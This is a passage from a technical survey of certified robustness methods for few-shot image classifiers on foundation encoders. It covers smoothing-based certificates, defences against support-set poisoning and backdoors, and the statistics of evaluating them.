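As with voting, the exact average over the noise, $\bar g(x)$, can't be computed, so the method estimates it with $\hat g$, the average over $n$ noisy copies. This causes a small problem for the prototype rule, because random error makes the squared distance $\|\hat g - e_c\|_2^2$ slightly larger on average than $\|\bar g(x) - e_c\|_2^2$.

Pautov and colleagues avoid this bias by drawing two independent sets of copies, with averages $\hat g_1$ and $\hat g_2$, and computing

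$$(\hat g_1 - e_c)^\top(\hat g_2 - e_c).$$

The errors in the two averages are independent and cancel in expectation, so this product is an unbiased estimate of the squared distance. The procedure uses Hoeffding's inequality to compute a confidence interval for the distance to each prototype from this estimate. It starts with 1,000 copies and adds more until the nearest prototype's interval lies entirely below the others. It then finds the second-closest prototype in the same way and computes a lower confidence bound on the distance to the boundary. If the intervals still overlap after 500,000 copies, the procedure abstains.

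The stated probability of a false certificate is about $(C+1)\alpha$ for $C$ classes, or 0.6% for five classes at $\alpha = 0.001$. This figure doesn't account for the procedure checking the intervals after every batch and stopping as soon as they separate, which allows up to 500 chances for a wrong answer. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative and may make up for this in practice, but a proof needs either a fixed number of copies or a smaller $\alpha$ for each check.

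A simpler procedure avoids both the paired averages and the search for the second-closest prototype. For vectors of length one, McDiarmid's inequality (a standard bound on how far a function of independent samples strays from its mean) gives

$$\|\hat g - \bar g(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\alpha)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\alpha$, in any number of dimensions. At $\alpha = 0.001$, the right-hand side is 0.047 for 10,000 copies and 0.015 for 100,000. The user computes the distance from $\hat g$ to every boundary, subtracts this allowance from the smallest and converts the result into a radius. In the example with three prototypes, where the margin is 0.025, 10,000 copies would not be enough for a certificate. With 100,000 copies the radius would be about 0.003.

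### Results with a small encoder

Pautov and colleagues tested the method on CUB200-2011, CIFAR-FS and *mini*ImageNet, with one or five support examples per class. Their encoder was a network of four convolutional layers and an extra layer that produces 512 coordinates, rather than a foundation model. They trained it on few-shot tasks, adding noise of standard deviation 1 to some of the pictures. They then certified 500 test pictures from each data set, by default with $\sigma = 1$.

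The certified accuracies appear only as curves. According to the accompanying text, training with noise improved robustness as well as accuracy without an attack, and relatively few noisy copies were enough for satisfactory results. At $\alpha = 0.001$, the procedure abstained on between 1.2% and 3.4% of the pictures. Certifying one bird picture took 0.044 seconds starting from 1,000 copies and 4.7 seconds starting from 100,000. These times depend on the size of the encoder, and CLIP would take much longer.

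Two properties of a model determine the radius: how stable its embeddings are under noise and how far apart it places the classes. A four-layer network trained with noise differs from a frozen foundation model in both, so the curves are a poor guide to what CLIP or DINOv2 would achieve, even if the code computes the distance correctly.

### Bounding the cosine

Feature-Space Smoothing, the method of Xia and colleagues, starts from the same averaged embedding but bounds an angle instead of a distance. The user first measures how much noise disturbs the query's embedding. The score is

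$$S(x) = \tfrac12\Big(1 + \mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(g(x+\varepsilon),\, g(x)\big)\big]\Big),$$

so a score of 1 means that noise leaves the embedding unchanged. The theorem states that if an attacker changes the query by at most $r$, then

$$\cos\big(\bar g(x'),\, g(x)\big) \;\ge\; 2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S(x)) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

as long as the right-hand side is positive. The left-hand side compares the averaged embedding of the altered query with the ordinary embedding of the original.

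Suppose the score is 0.95, so noisy copies have an average cosine of 0.90 with the clean embedding, and let both $\sigma$ and $r$ be 0.25. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.95) = 1.645$. Subtracting $r/\sigma = 1$ leaves 0.645, and $\Phi(0.645) = 0.74$. The cosine is therefore at least $2 \times 0.74 - 1 = 0.48$.

The proof fixes the original embedding $g(x)$ and gives any image $z$ the score $\frac12(1 + g(z)^\top g(x))$, which lies between 0 and 1. The argument used for voting then limits how fast the average of this score can fall as the query changes. The bound also holds for the cosine, because an average of unit vectors has length at most one, and dividing a positive inner product by such a length cannot lower it.

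A cosine of 0.48 doesn't guarantee a class. The user has to compare it with the angle between the query's embedding and the nearest decision boundary. For a head that picks the class vector $t_c$ with the highest cosine, let $a_c = g(x)^\top t_c$, with every $t_c$ scaled to length one. The prediction $y$ beats a rival $c$ whenever the cosine stays above

$$\gamma_c = \sqrt{1 - \frac{(a_y-a_c)^2}{\|t_y-t_c\|_2^2}} .$$

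Xia and colleagues take the largest threshold $\gamma$ over all rivals, so the error with the second-closest class doesn't arise. Solving the theorem for $r$ gives the certified radius

$$R = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(S(x)) - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\right)\right).$$

Suppose the query has cosine 0.9 with the dog prototype and 0.1 with the cat prototype, and the two prototypes have cosine 0.1 with each other. The threshold is then 0.80, and with the score and noise above, the certified radius is 0.09. At $r = 0.25$, the bound of 0.48 is below the threshold, so the prediction is not certified at that distance.

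A radius is much harder to obtain with class names. The query from the section on LeFCert has cosine 0.30 with "dog" and 0.20 with "cat". If the cosine between the two names is 0.80, the threshold is 0.987. The noisy copies have an average cosine of 0.90 before any attack, which is below the threshold, so this query has no certificate.

The cosine bound is so loose because it allows for movement of the embedding in any direction, including directions that never reach a boundary. Measuring the distance from the averaged embedding to the boundary can avoid this. If noise shrinks the averaged embedding to 0.9 times the clean one, the formula of Korzh and colleagues, applied to every rival, gives a radius of 0.18 for the prototype query and 0.045 for the class-name query. A user who knows the head in advance should generally compute this radius as well.

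Accounting for sampling error would lower all of these figures. Xia and colleagues estimate the score from 10,000 noisy copies. They describe a lower confidence bound for their baseline voting classifier, but none for their own score. With Hoeffding's inequality, an observed score of 0.95 would give a lower bound of 0.931 at 99.9% confidence, and the guaranteed cosine at $r = 0.25$ would fall from 0.48 to 0.37. A bound that accounts for how little the cosines vary would usually reduce these values less.

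### Making a frozen encoder steadier

To raise the score of a frozen encoder, Xia and colleagues use the small denoiser and feature mapper that the previous section introduced.

The denoiser trains first, learning to restore the clean pixels and to produce a picture whose embedding is close to that of the clean picture. The mapper then learns a small correction, which it adds to the denoised picture's embedding. Three further loss terms encourage a high cosine similarity between the corrected and clean embeddings, encourage the corrected embedding's coordinates to keep their usual means and spreads, and push the correction toward zero when there is no noise. As with voting, the theorem still holds with the added networks, as long as the user scales the corrected embedding to length one before averaging.

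Xia and colleagues first report how robust the embedding is without any classifier. The table shows results at $\sigma = 0.5$ on 2,500 ImageNet images. An image counts as protected at a given radius if its guaranteed cosine there is above 0.5.

| Encoder | Average radius, encoder alone | Average radius, with added networks | Protected at 0.25 | Protected at 0.5 | Protected at 0.625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
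| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 94.3% | 37.2% | 9.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 98.1% | 56.4% | 19.4% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 74.0% | 22.0% | 4.1% |

The last three columns are for encoders with the added networks. Without these networks, CLIP protects only 2.6% of the pictures at 0.25 and none at 0.5.

For classification, Xia and colleagues trained a head on the same 50 ImageNet classes and certified its predictions, again at $\sigma = 0.5$.

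| Encoder with added networks | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 79.0% | 72.6% | 63.6% | 50.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 85.6% | 81.3% | 76.7% | 64.0% |
| EVA-CLIP | 76.3% | 71.3% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

These certified accuracies are within four percentage points of those for voting with the same networks, and neither method is consistently ahead. Most of the gain comes from the denoiser. At radius 0.5, CLIP's certified accuracy was 37.0% with neither network, 42.9% with the mapper alone, 61.5% with the denoiser alone and 72.6% with both.

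The two tables can't both be based on the same score. The threshold $\gamma$ is never below 0, so a radius of 1 at $\sigma = 0.5$ requires $\Phi^{-1}(S) \ge 2$, even for the most favourable boundary. A picture with such a score would be protected up to a radius of 0.66 in the first table. Yet only 9.2% of the pictures are protected at 0.625 with CLIP, while 50.0% have a certified correct class at radius 1. Xia and colleagues attribute the stronger classification results to wide margins between classes, but even the widest possible margin couldn't explain the difference.

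A likely explanation is that the score was computed on the output of the trained head. The head turns the embedding into a new vector before comparing it with the class prototypes, and training may have made that vector much steadier under noise than the embedding. The theorem would still hold, because the encoder and the head together count as one encoder. But the certificate would apply only to that head, and the classification results wouldn't show that a single certificate for the embedding works for many tasks.

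In the retrieval test, which uses no trained head, Xia and colleagues compared embeddings of captioned photographs from MS COCO directly with embeddings of captions. At $\sigma = 0.125$, CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 56.1% of the pictures when there was no attack. The certified share was 19.6% at radius 0.125 and 0.1% at radius 0.375. For SigLIP 2, the figures were 67.7%, 32.4% and 4.8%. The margins are small because competing captions are often nearly synonymous. Even these certified shares look higher than the formula would suggest. With the margins of the class-name query above, a radius of 0.125 would require the embeddings of the noisy copies to have an average cosine above 0.999 with the clean embedding.

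The class vectors of a few-shot prototype head are closer together than those of a head trained on 100 pictures per class, but probably not as close as the vectors for thousands of captions. The prototype head's certified accuracy is likely to lie between these two results, and only a test on the task can show where.

### Averaging or voting?

Averaging is most useful when someone wants to use the same query with many heads, because they can compute the distance to the boundary for several kinds of head from one averaged embedding.

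| Head | Distance that the averaged embedding must move |
|---|---|
| Nearest prototype | $m_c$, smallest over all rivals |
| Linear probe | Gap between the scores of $y$ and $c$, divided by $\|w_y-w_c\|_2$, smallest over all rivals |
| Class names | The same, with $t_c$ in place of $w_c$ |
| FCert with Euclidean distance | At least half the gap between the two lowest class scores |

The FCert entry follows because moving the embedding by some distance changes its distance to each support example by at most that amount, so the trimmed mean of those distances also changes by at most that amount. In every row, dividing the required movement by $L$ gives a certified radius.

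Voting can also reuse stored embeddings, but it needs the embedding of every noisy copy, whereas averaging needs only one vector per query. Averaging also gives a stronger confidence statement. If the estimated average is within 0.047 of the true one, every distance in the table is accurate to within 0.047, whichever head is used. A single error probability of 0.1% therefore covers any number of heads, which isn't true of voting.

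Averaging can give a much smaller radius than voting because it counts how far each noisy copy's embedding is inside the dog side of the boundary, while voting counts a full vote for "dog" even if the embedding is barely inside. In the earlier class-name query, the averaged embedding is 0.14 from the boundary. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the dog side, then before any allowance for sampling, voting gives a radius of 0.58 at $\sigma = 0.25$ and averaging gives 0.045, about a thirteenth as much.

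The difference is largest for heads with small margins, including most that use CLIP's class names. It shrinks when the classes are far apart and noise hardly changes the embedding. Voting also works with heads whose boundaries can't be computed, such as a small network fitted to the support set. Voting is therefore the better default for a single few-shot classifier, but averaging becomes attractive when there are many heads or they are not yet known.

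The two certificates aren't interchangeable, because a prototype head applied to the averaged embedding may give a different answer from a majority vote over the same copies.

### Certifying changes in meaning

A radius in pixels covers little ordinary variation, since a photo of the same dog from another angle is far from the original in l2 distance. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) certifies the predictions of CLIP-type models along a path in the embedding space that represents a change in meaning.

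The user describes the change with two sentences, such as "A photo of a gyoza" and "A photo of triangular gyoza". Their embeddings span a plane. The method splits the picture's embedding into a part that lies in this plane and a part perpendicular to it. It then rotates the part in the plane towards the second sentence and keeps the other part fixed. Let $\varphi$ be the angle, $k$ the length of the part in the plane, $q_1$ and $q_2$ two perpendicular directions of length one in the plane, and $z_\perp$ the fixed part. The path is

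$$z(\varphi) = k\,(\cos\varphi\; q_1 + \sin\varphi\; q_2) + z_\perp .$$

The difference between the scores of two classes along this path has the form $A\cos\varphi + B\sin\varphi + C$. The method finds every point where the prediction changes by solving for the angles at which this difference is zero. In one example, a picture of a gyoza (a Japanese dumpling) keeps its label for the first 77% of the path towards "triangular", after which the prediction changes to "samosa". The calculation is exact and needs no noise or sampling. It would also work for the prototype rule and a linear probe, because their score differences have the same form.

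The certificate covers only embeddings on the path, so it applies to real triangular gyoza only where their embeddings lie on it. Yang and colleagues address this with a tolerance $\delta$. If the predicted class outscores every rival class $c$ by more than $\delta\,\|t_y-t_c\|_2$, the prediction also holds for every embedding within distance $\delta$ of the path.

Yang and colleagues don't measure how large $\delta$ has to be, and they make a strong formal assumption, which defines $\delta$ as a bound on the distance between the embeddings of a matching picture and text. For CLIP, a picture and its caption often have a cosine of about 0.30, which corresponds to a distance of 1.18. But the score difference cannot exceed $\|t_y-t_c\|_2$, so no prediction can be certified once $\delta$ reaches 1. They acknowledge that the bound becomes conservative when the gap between pictures and texts is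 large. $\delta$ is more useful if it measures how far real pictures stray from the path, but the user would then need pictures of the change to estimate it.

Yang and colleagues tested the path by comparing it with a curve fitted through the embeddings of pictures that show the change step by step. They measured the share of each route on which the prediction stays the same, then took the difference between the two shares. The baseline, ExactLine, follows a straight line between two pictures.

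| Data set and change | ExactLine | Path towards a sentence | Path towards a reference picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, texture (generated pictures) | 18.1% | 7.4% | 6.7% |
| Flowers, shape (generated pictures) | 19.3% | 8.7% | 6.6% |
| Cars, colour (real pictures) | 32.8% | 11.3% | 6.2% |
| Aircraft, viewpoint (real pictures) | 31.9% | 26.8% | 27.4% |
| Aircraft, background (real pictures) | 13.0% | 14.9% | 11.0% |

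The new paths were usually closer to the fitted curve than ExactLine, though not for every change. With real pictures, the test is partly circular because CLIP itself ordered them. A difference of zero, which occurs in several other tests, can mean that the prediction never changed on either path.

An attacker can alter pixels without following the path, so this certificate doesn't protect against the attacks in the rest of the section. It is better suited to checking whether a classifier is likely to fail when an object's lighting, background or shape changes.

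## Certifying when support images change slightly or the query changes too

A smoothed encoder limits how far an embedding can move when its image changes slightly, whether that image is a support image or the query. LeFCert-L, a variant of LeFCert from Lai and colleagues, uses this limit against an attacker who may alter at most $T$ support images in total, each by at most $r$ in l2 distance.

This attacker is weaker than the one in FCert and LeFCert, who can replace an image with any other, so a proof can hold for more altered images. The proof covers only attacks that don't change the labels, because relabelling a dog image as "cat" would put an embedding among the cats that is far from the one it replaced.

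### How small changes limit the score

If a support image changes by at most $r$, its averaged embedding moves by at most $Lr$, so its distance to the query or the class name also changes by at most $Lr$. Here $L \approx 0.80/\sigma$ is the Lipschitz constant from the previous section. Lai and colleagues use $\sigma = 1$ and $r = 0.1$, so each distance can change by at most 0.08. They also replace cosine distance with Euclidean distance.

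LeFCert's score never falls when one of its distances grows. To find the highest score an attacker can cause by altering $t$ examples of a class, the algorithm tries every subset of that size. For each subset, it adds $Lr$ to those examples' distances, sorts and trims the lists again, and computes the score. The largest result is the upper bound. The lower bound is the smallest result when $Lr is subtracted instead. The certificate compares the two bounds as LeFCert does.

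Ten examples per class have 1,024 subsets, which a computer checks quickly, but twenty have over a million. The search has one advantage over LeFCert's own bounds: it requires the attacker to shift both lists of distances with the same examples, while LeFCert's bounds allow different examples for each list.

Suppose a task has five examples per class, $K'=2$ and no class-name term, so the score is the median distance. The dog images are at distances 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 from the query, and the cat images are at 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 1.00 and 1.05.

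| Examples altered in the class | Highest dog score, any replacement | Highest dog score, small changes | Lowest cat score, any replacement | Lowest cat score, small changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 3 | No limit | 0.78 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 5 | No limit | 0.78 | 0 | 0.87 |

An attacker who can replace pictures freely wins by altering three of them. If the attacker can make only small changes, so that each distance moves by at most 0.08, then the median also moves by at most 0.08. Altering all ten pictures then fails, because 0.78 is below 0.87.

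With the class name included, altering any number of examples changes the score of class $c$ by at most

$$Lr\,\big(K - 2K' + \lambda u^c\big).$$

In Lai and colleagues' setting, with $K=10$, $K'=4$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, this is about 0.20 for a query at distance 1.2 from the class name. If the predicted class leads every rival by more than 0.40, the prediction stays the same even if all 50 support images change, and the user doesn't need the subset search to prove it.

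### What a distance of 0.1 allows

Lai and colleagues describe the permitted changes as imperceptible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one brightness step is 1/255, and changing $n$ values by one step gives a distance of $\sqrt{n}/255$. With $r = 0.1$, the attacker can change 650 values by one step, which is 0.4% of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour picture, or change a single value by 25 steps. Changing every value by one step would give a distance of 1.52, far over the limit.

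The paper doesn't state the pixel scale, and the other common scales allow smaller changes. The diffusion models' scale of −1 to 1 would reduce the 650 values to 162. CLIP's usual preprocessing divides pixel values by about 0.27, so a distance of 0.1 measured after that step would allow about 47. Checking where the code adds the noise would show which scale applies to $r = 0.1$.

Even on the most generous scale, the published attacks fall well outside LeFCert-L's budget, and an attacker can exceed it many times over with changes a person can't see. Oldewage and colleagues changed pixels by up to 5% of their range, which can give a distance of 19 on a picture of this size. The faint noise in Liu and colleagues' backdoor can reach 4.6 on much smaller pictures. With $r = 4.6$ and $\sigma = 1$, $Lr$ would be 3.7, more than the largest possible distance between two embeddings, so the bound would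 provide no information.

### Adding a denoiser

Noise with $\sigma = 1$ is very strong if pixel values run from 0 to 1. *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* adapts frozen models to noise by learning image and text prompts together. This method doesn't suit LeFCert-L if the user learns the prompts from the support set, because the encoder would then depend on images the attacker may alter.

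LeFCert-LD instead uses the method of Carlini and colleagues to clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model before it reaches the encoder. The Lipschitz constant stays the same because the embeddings still have length one.

The table shows certified accuracy on the 5-way 10-shot tasks, with 50 queries per data set.

| Data set | Method | No attack | $T=1$ | $T=3$ | $T=5$ | $T=7$ | $T=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
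| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert-L | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert-LD | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| *tiered*ImageNet | LeFCert-L | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| *tiered*ImageNet | LeFCert-LD | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| CUB200-2011 | LeFCert-L | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| CUB200-2011 | LeFCert-LD | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

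Lai and colleagues emphasise LeFCert-LD's score of 0.48 on *tiered*ImageNet at $T=7$, where FCert, DPA and nearest neighbours all score 0. But the guarantees for those methods let the attacker replace support images with anything, so LeFCert-LD faces a much weaker attacker. At $T=3$ on the same data set, LeFCert scores 0.92 against 0.74 for LeFCert-LD, and its guarantee also covers small changes. The extra constraint therefore helps only from about $T=5$, where LeFCert's certificate ends. The zero-shot classifier, which scores 99% on a similar subset of ImageNet, remains a harder baseline to beat.

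The denoiser helps most on *tiered*ImageNet, which is part of the diffusion model's training data. For CIFAR-FS, Lai and colleagues trained their own diffusion model for 32 × 32 images, and it lowered the accuracy measured without an attack from 0.76 to 0.68. Images that small have far fewer pixels from which to recover their content under heavy noise.

### The running time

LeFCert-LD took 3,678 seconds on *tiered*ImageNet and LeFCert-L took 51. According to the timing table's caption, these times cover ten episodes, each with one support set and its five queries, but according to the text they cover only one. An episode has 55 pictures with 1,000 noisy copies each, so it needs 55,000 passes through the denoiser. That works out to 15 passes a second if the 3,678 seconds cover one episode, or 150 if they cover ten. Lai and colleagues used a single RTX 3090 graphics card, and 15 passes a second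 is much more plausible for a large diffusion model on that card. In that case, the ten episodes took about ten hours.

Most of the computation is on the support set, and the user can store the resulting averaged embeddings. Each further query then needs only 1,000 passes, or about 67 seconds at the slower speed.

### The sampling error

The Lipschitz bound applies to the exact average over the noise, but the program averages only 1,000 copies. The root-mean-square error of such an average can be as large as $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.03$, a considerable part of the 0.08 that the attacker may move an embedding. A guarantee must allow for a larger error because it has to cover unlucky samples. McDiarmid's inequality, which the previous section used for the same purpose, gives an allowance of 0.15 per embedding at 99.9% confidence.

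Lai and colleagues do discuss this error. Their appendix proposes widening every distance by a margin from Hoeffding's inequality,

$$t = 2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

which for 1,000 copies is 0.12 at 99.9% confidence and 0.09 at 95%. Either margin is larger than the attacker's 0.08. But the published algorithm adds only $Lr$, and the paper states no confidence level, so it is unclear whether the reported accuracies include the margin. The derivation also has a gap. Hoeffding's inequality concerns an average of single numbers, and a distance between two averaged vectors isn't one.

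The real errors are probably much smaller than these margins. An embedding has hundreds of coordinates, and most of a random error tends to lie in directions that hardly affect the distance to the query. The reported figures may therefore be close to the exact values, but without a valid margin they are estimates, not certificates. Using 100,000 copies would reduce McDiarmid's allowance to 0.015, but it would increase LeFCert-LD's time from 3,678 seconds to more than four days.

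### When the query changes as well

To cover a backdoor attack whose trigger changes the query by up to $\rho$, a certificate has to show that

$$M(x'; D_p) = M(x; D)$$

for every permitted support set $D_p$ and every $x'$ within distance $\rho$ of $x$. Separate certificates for the support set and the query don't add up to this, because each assumes that the other stays fixed.

Some certified backdoor defences prove less. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) guarantees that $M(x'; D_p) = M(x'; D)$, with the triggered query $x'$ on both sides. In the earlier example of an encoder that places every picture with a certain sticker among the cats, both sides are "cat", so the guarantee holds even though the classifier gives the wrong answer the attacker wanted. The comparison set $D$ also removes only the trigger patterns from the training pictures and, read literally, keeps the attacker's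 labels.

RAB trains classifiers on many copies of the training set, each with different Gaussian noise added, and takes a vote. If $\delta_i$ is the pattern added to example $i$, the answer stays the same as long as $\sqrt{\sum_i \|\delta_i\|_2^2}$ is below the certified radius. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2023) note in the conference version that, to state a certificate, the user needs upper limits on the size of the trigger and the number of poisoned examples, and has to control the training. A few-shot user controls the training of the head but not of the encoder.

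The same idea gives a combined proof for few-shot classifiers. Treat the support images and the query as one long input, add noise to all of it and classify. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues then applies to the vote. With certified radius $R$, the answer for the clean query survives whenever

$$\rho^2 + T r^2 < R^2 .$$

Suppose 900 of 1,000 noisy versions give "dog" at $\sigma = 1$. After allowing for sampling error at 99.9% confidence, $R$ is about 1.1. All 50 support images could then change by 0.1 each, and the query by up to 0.84. The vote can use the noisy embeddings that LeFCert-L already computes, grouping the first noisy copy of every image together, then the second, and so on. Whether a single noisy copy of each image is enough to classify well has to be measured.

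Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *BagFlip*, prove the full guarantee, in which the triggered query gets the same answer as the clean query. Each voter trains on a random sample of the training examples, with some features and labels flipped at random, and then classifies a copy of the query with some features also flipped at random. The budget limits how many examples the attacker alters and how many features change in each. This suits malware detection, where an attacker might add a line of code to harmless programs in the training set and later add the same line to malware so that it passes as harmless.

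Zhang and colleagues report that BagFlip gives better certificates against backdoors than earlier methods, and they call the earlier l2 certificates of Weber and colleagues practically ineffective in high dimensions. But BagFlip would be awkward to use for few-shot classification of photographs. Its exact calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of features, though there is a faster approximation. A picture of the usual size has 150,528 features. Random sampling also leaves some voters without an example of the right class, as in ordinary bagging.

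*PECAN* (2023), by Yuhao Zhang and others, splits the training data into separate parts, trains a network on each, and applies an existing query certificate to every network. A few-shot version would need little computation, because the same averaged embedding of the query can be used to compute a radius for every part's classifier. Suppose ten parts all vote "dog", and eight of them have a certified radius of at least $\rho$. A trigger of size at most $\rho$ in the query could change the other two votes to "cat", and each altered support example could change one more vote. Two altered examples would leave "dog" ahead by 6–4, and a third could produce a tie.

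FCert can be extended in a similar way. If it uses Euclidean distances from the query's averaged embedding, a change of $\rho$ to the query moves every distance by at most $L\rho$. The certificate against the group attack becomes

$$\overline{R}^{\hat y}(t) + L\rho \;<\; \underline{R}^{c}(T-t) - L\rho \quad \text{for every } c\ne\hat y \text{ and } t = 0, \dots, T.$$

For the five dogs and five cats above, with $\sigma = 1$ and exact averages, the certificate covers query changes smaller than 0.157 if the support set is clean, 0.125 if the attacker replaces one example with anything, and 0.094 if the attacker replaces two. The support embeddings don't need noise here.

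A search found no published work that applies the combined certificates RAB, BagFlip or PECAN to few-shot classifiers. Wang and colleagues mention poisoning certificates based on randomized smoothing but exclude them because they cover only changes of limited size.

None of these proofs would cover Liu and colleagues' backdoor. Its 25 support images can move by a combined ℓ2 distance of 23 and the trigger can move the query by 28, for a total ℓ2 distance of 36. Even if all 100,000 votes agree at $\sigma = 1$, the certified radius is only 3.81.

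## Running the test and reading the result

To judge a classifier, the user has to certify many queries from many tasks and count the successes. The procedure is the same for every certificate.

1. Fix the encoder, the preprocessing, the head, all settings and the attacker's budget. If the certificate relies on sampling, also fix the number of noisy copies $n$ and the error probability $\alpha$.
2. Draw a task by picking $C$ test classes at random, then $K$ support pictures and a few different pictures as queries from each class.
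3. Build the classifier from the support set and certify every query. Save a row for each query with the task number, the true class, the prediction, and $T^*$ or the radius. If the procedure abstained, record that instead.
4. Repeat with new tasks, compute certified accuracy at every budget and plot it.

The curve starts at the classifier's ordinary accuracy and never rises as the budget grows. Plotting the whole curve guards against choosing a budget that favors one method.

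An abstention counts as an error. If a classifier gets 430 of 500 queries right, gets 50 wrong and abstains on 20, its accuracy is 86%. Leaving out the abstentions would raise it to about 90%, so the user should report the number of abstentions separately.

A result based on noise sampling needs two confidence statements. The error probability $\alpha$ accounts for the noise used to compute each certificate, and a confidence interval accounts for the choice of tasks and queries. To be 95% sure that all certificates in a test of 500 queries hold, the user can set $\alpha$ to $0.05/500 = 0.0001$. FCert and DPA use no noise, so they need only the confidence interval.

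### How little a small test settles

Wang and colleagues use only 100 queries per data set by default, and Lai and colleagues use 50 in their main image test. LeFCert's score of 0.96 on CIFAR-FS at $T=3$ therefore means that 48 of 50 queries were correct and certified. The exact binomial 95% interval for this score runs from 86% to 99.5%. For a score of 90 out of 100, it runs from 82% to 95%.

These intervals treat the queries as independent, but queries from one task share a support set, and an unlucky support set lowers accuracy on all of them. *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that a linear probe on CLIP embeddings averaged 83% ± 0.87 points on traffic signs, over 600 5-way 5-shot tasks with 75 queries each. That interval implies that accuracy varied between tasks with a standard deviation of about 11 points, whereas 75 independent queries would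 have given 4.3. A task's 75 queries therefore carried about as much information as 12 independent ones.

The loss is smaller with five queries per task, where the same degree of dependence would make 50 queries equivalent to about 39 independent ones. It is severe in Lai and colleagues' collective test, where the 500 queries per data set would be equivalent to about 14. That test also uses only one support set per data set, so it cannot measure how much the result would change with another.

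Running both methods on the same tasks makes a comparison more precise, because a task that is hard for one method tends to be hard for the other. Let $s$ be the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between the two methods' accuracies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap $\Delta$ at the usual 95% level, the number of tasks $J$ must satisfy

$$J \;\ge\; \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\, s^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

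The table applies this formula to a gap of 5 points.

| Test | $s$, in points | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 queries per task, different tasks for each method | 24.0 | 181 |
| 5 queries per task, same tasks for both | 17.2 | 93 |
| 75 queries per task, different tasks for each method | 15.6 | 76 |
| 75 queries per task, same tasks for both | 8.9 | 25 |

The rows with five queries assume accuracies of 85% and 80% and independent queries. When the methods share tasks, these rows also assume that only the better method is right on 10% of queries and only the other is right on 5%. The rows with 75 queries use the standard deviation of 11 points from the traffic-sign data and the correlation of 0.675 that Lafargue and colleagues measured between two methods on those data. Both figures are for ordinary accuracy. Certified accuracy may vary more, so the user should estimate $s$ from a pilot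 run of perhaps 20 tasks. Published tests with 10 or 20 tasks of five queries are far too small to reliably detect a gap of 5 points.

Drawing more tasks stops helping once they reuse the same pictures. A 5-way 5-shot task with one query per class uses 30 pictures, so the 1,770 test pictures of CUB200-2011 are enough for only 59 tasks with no pictures in common. An interval computed from thousands of overlapping tasks shows only how the score would vary on those same pictures. For CLIP with a linear probe, Lafargue and colleagues obtained an interval of ±0.28 points from 600 overlapping tasks and ±1.88 from tasks that shared no pictures. The wider interval is the relevant one for classifying new photographs.

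One study recommends using separate tasks and paired comparisons, which settled 94 of its 135 comparisons between methods. Checking whether the two methods' individual intervals overlapped settled only 57. About five queries per class gave the narrowest intervals for 5-shot tasks, and about seven did for 10-shot tasks. A small data set can still leave a comparison unsettled. On 1,500 aircraft pictures, a paired 5-shot comparison of CLIP with DINOv2 gave a difference of 2.3 points with an interval of ±7.4.

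### What a user can certify in deployment

The theorem of Wang and colleagues starts from the clean support set $D$, but a user in deployment sees only the one that arrived, $D_p$, which may already be poisoned. As the first section explained, a certificate at size $T$ computed on $D_p$ still proves that the clean set would have given the same answer, because replacing examples is symmetric:

$$D_p \in \mathcal{B}(D,T) \iff D \in \mathcal{B}(D_p,T).$$

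The argument also works when the budget limits the l2 distance of each change. It fails for one-sided budgets. If the attacker can only add examples, for instance, the user needs a certificate against removing them.

Poisoning can shrink a certificate even when it doesn't change the answer. The table uses the earlier FCert example with five dogs, five cats and $K'=2$, under the group attack.

| Received support set | Dog distances | Cat distances | Answer | $T^*$ |
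|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.30, 0.41 | 0.38, 0.44, 0.47, 0.52, 0.60 | Dog | 2 |
| Two nearest dogs replaced | 0.25, 0.30, 0.41, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.38, 0.44, 0.47, 0.52, 0.60 | Dog | 0 |
| All five cats replaced | 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.30, 0.41 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Cat | 2 |

In the second row, the answer is still "dog", as the clean certificate guaranteed. But the user, who doesn't have the clean set, computes $T^*=0$ and can't prove it.

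For FCert, LeFCert and DPA with fixed slots, each altered example lowers $T^*$ by at most one. After an attack that alters $T$ examples, a user is therefore sure to get a certificate at size $T$ only if the clean set had one at size $2T$. Published scores come from clean sets, so the relevant figure is certified accuracy at $2T$. For example, in Lai and colleagues' larger test on CIFAR-FS, at least 72% of FCert's answers stay correct if an attacker alters two examples, but the user is sure of being able to certify only 37%, the score at $T=4$. With ten examples per class, these certificates end at $T=4$, so the user has no assurance of getting a certificate against three altered examples.

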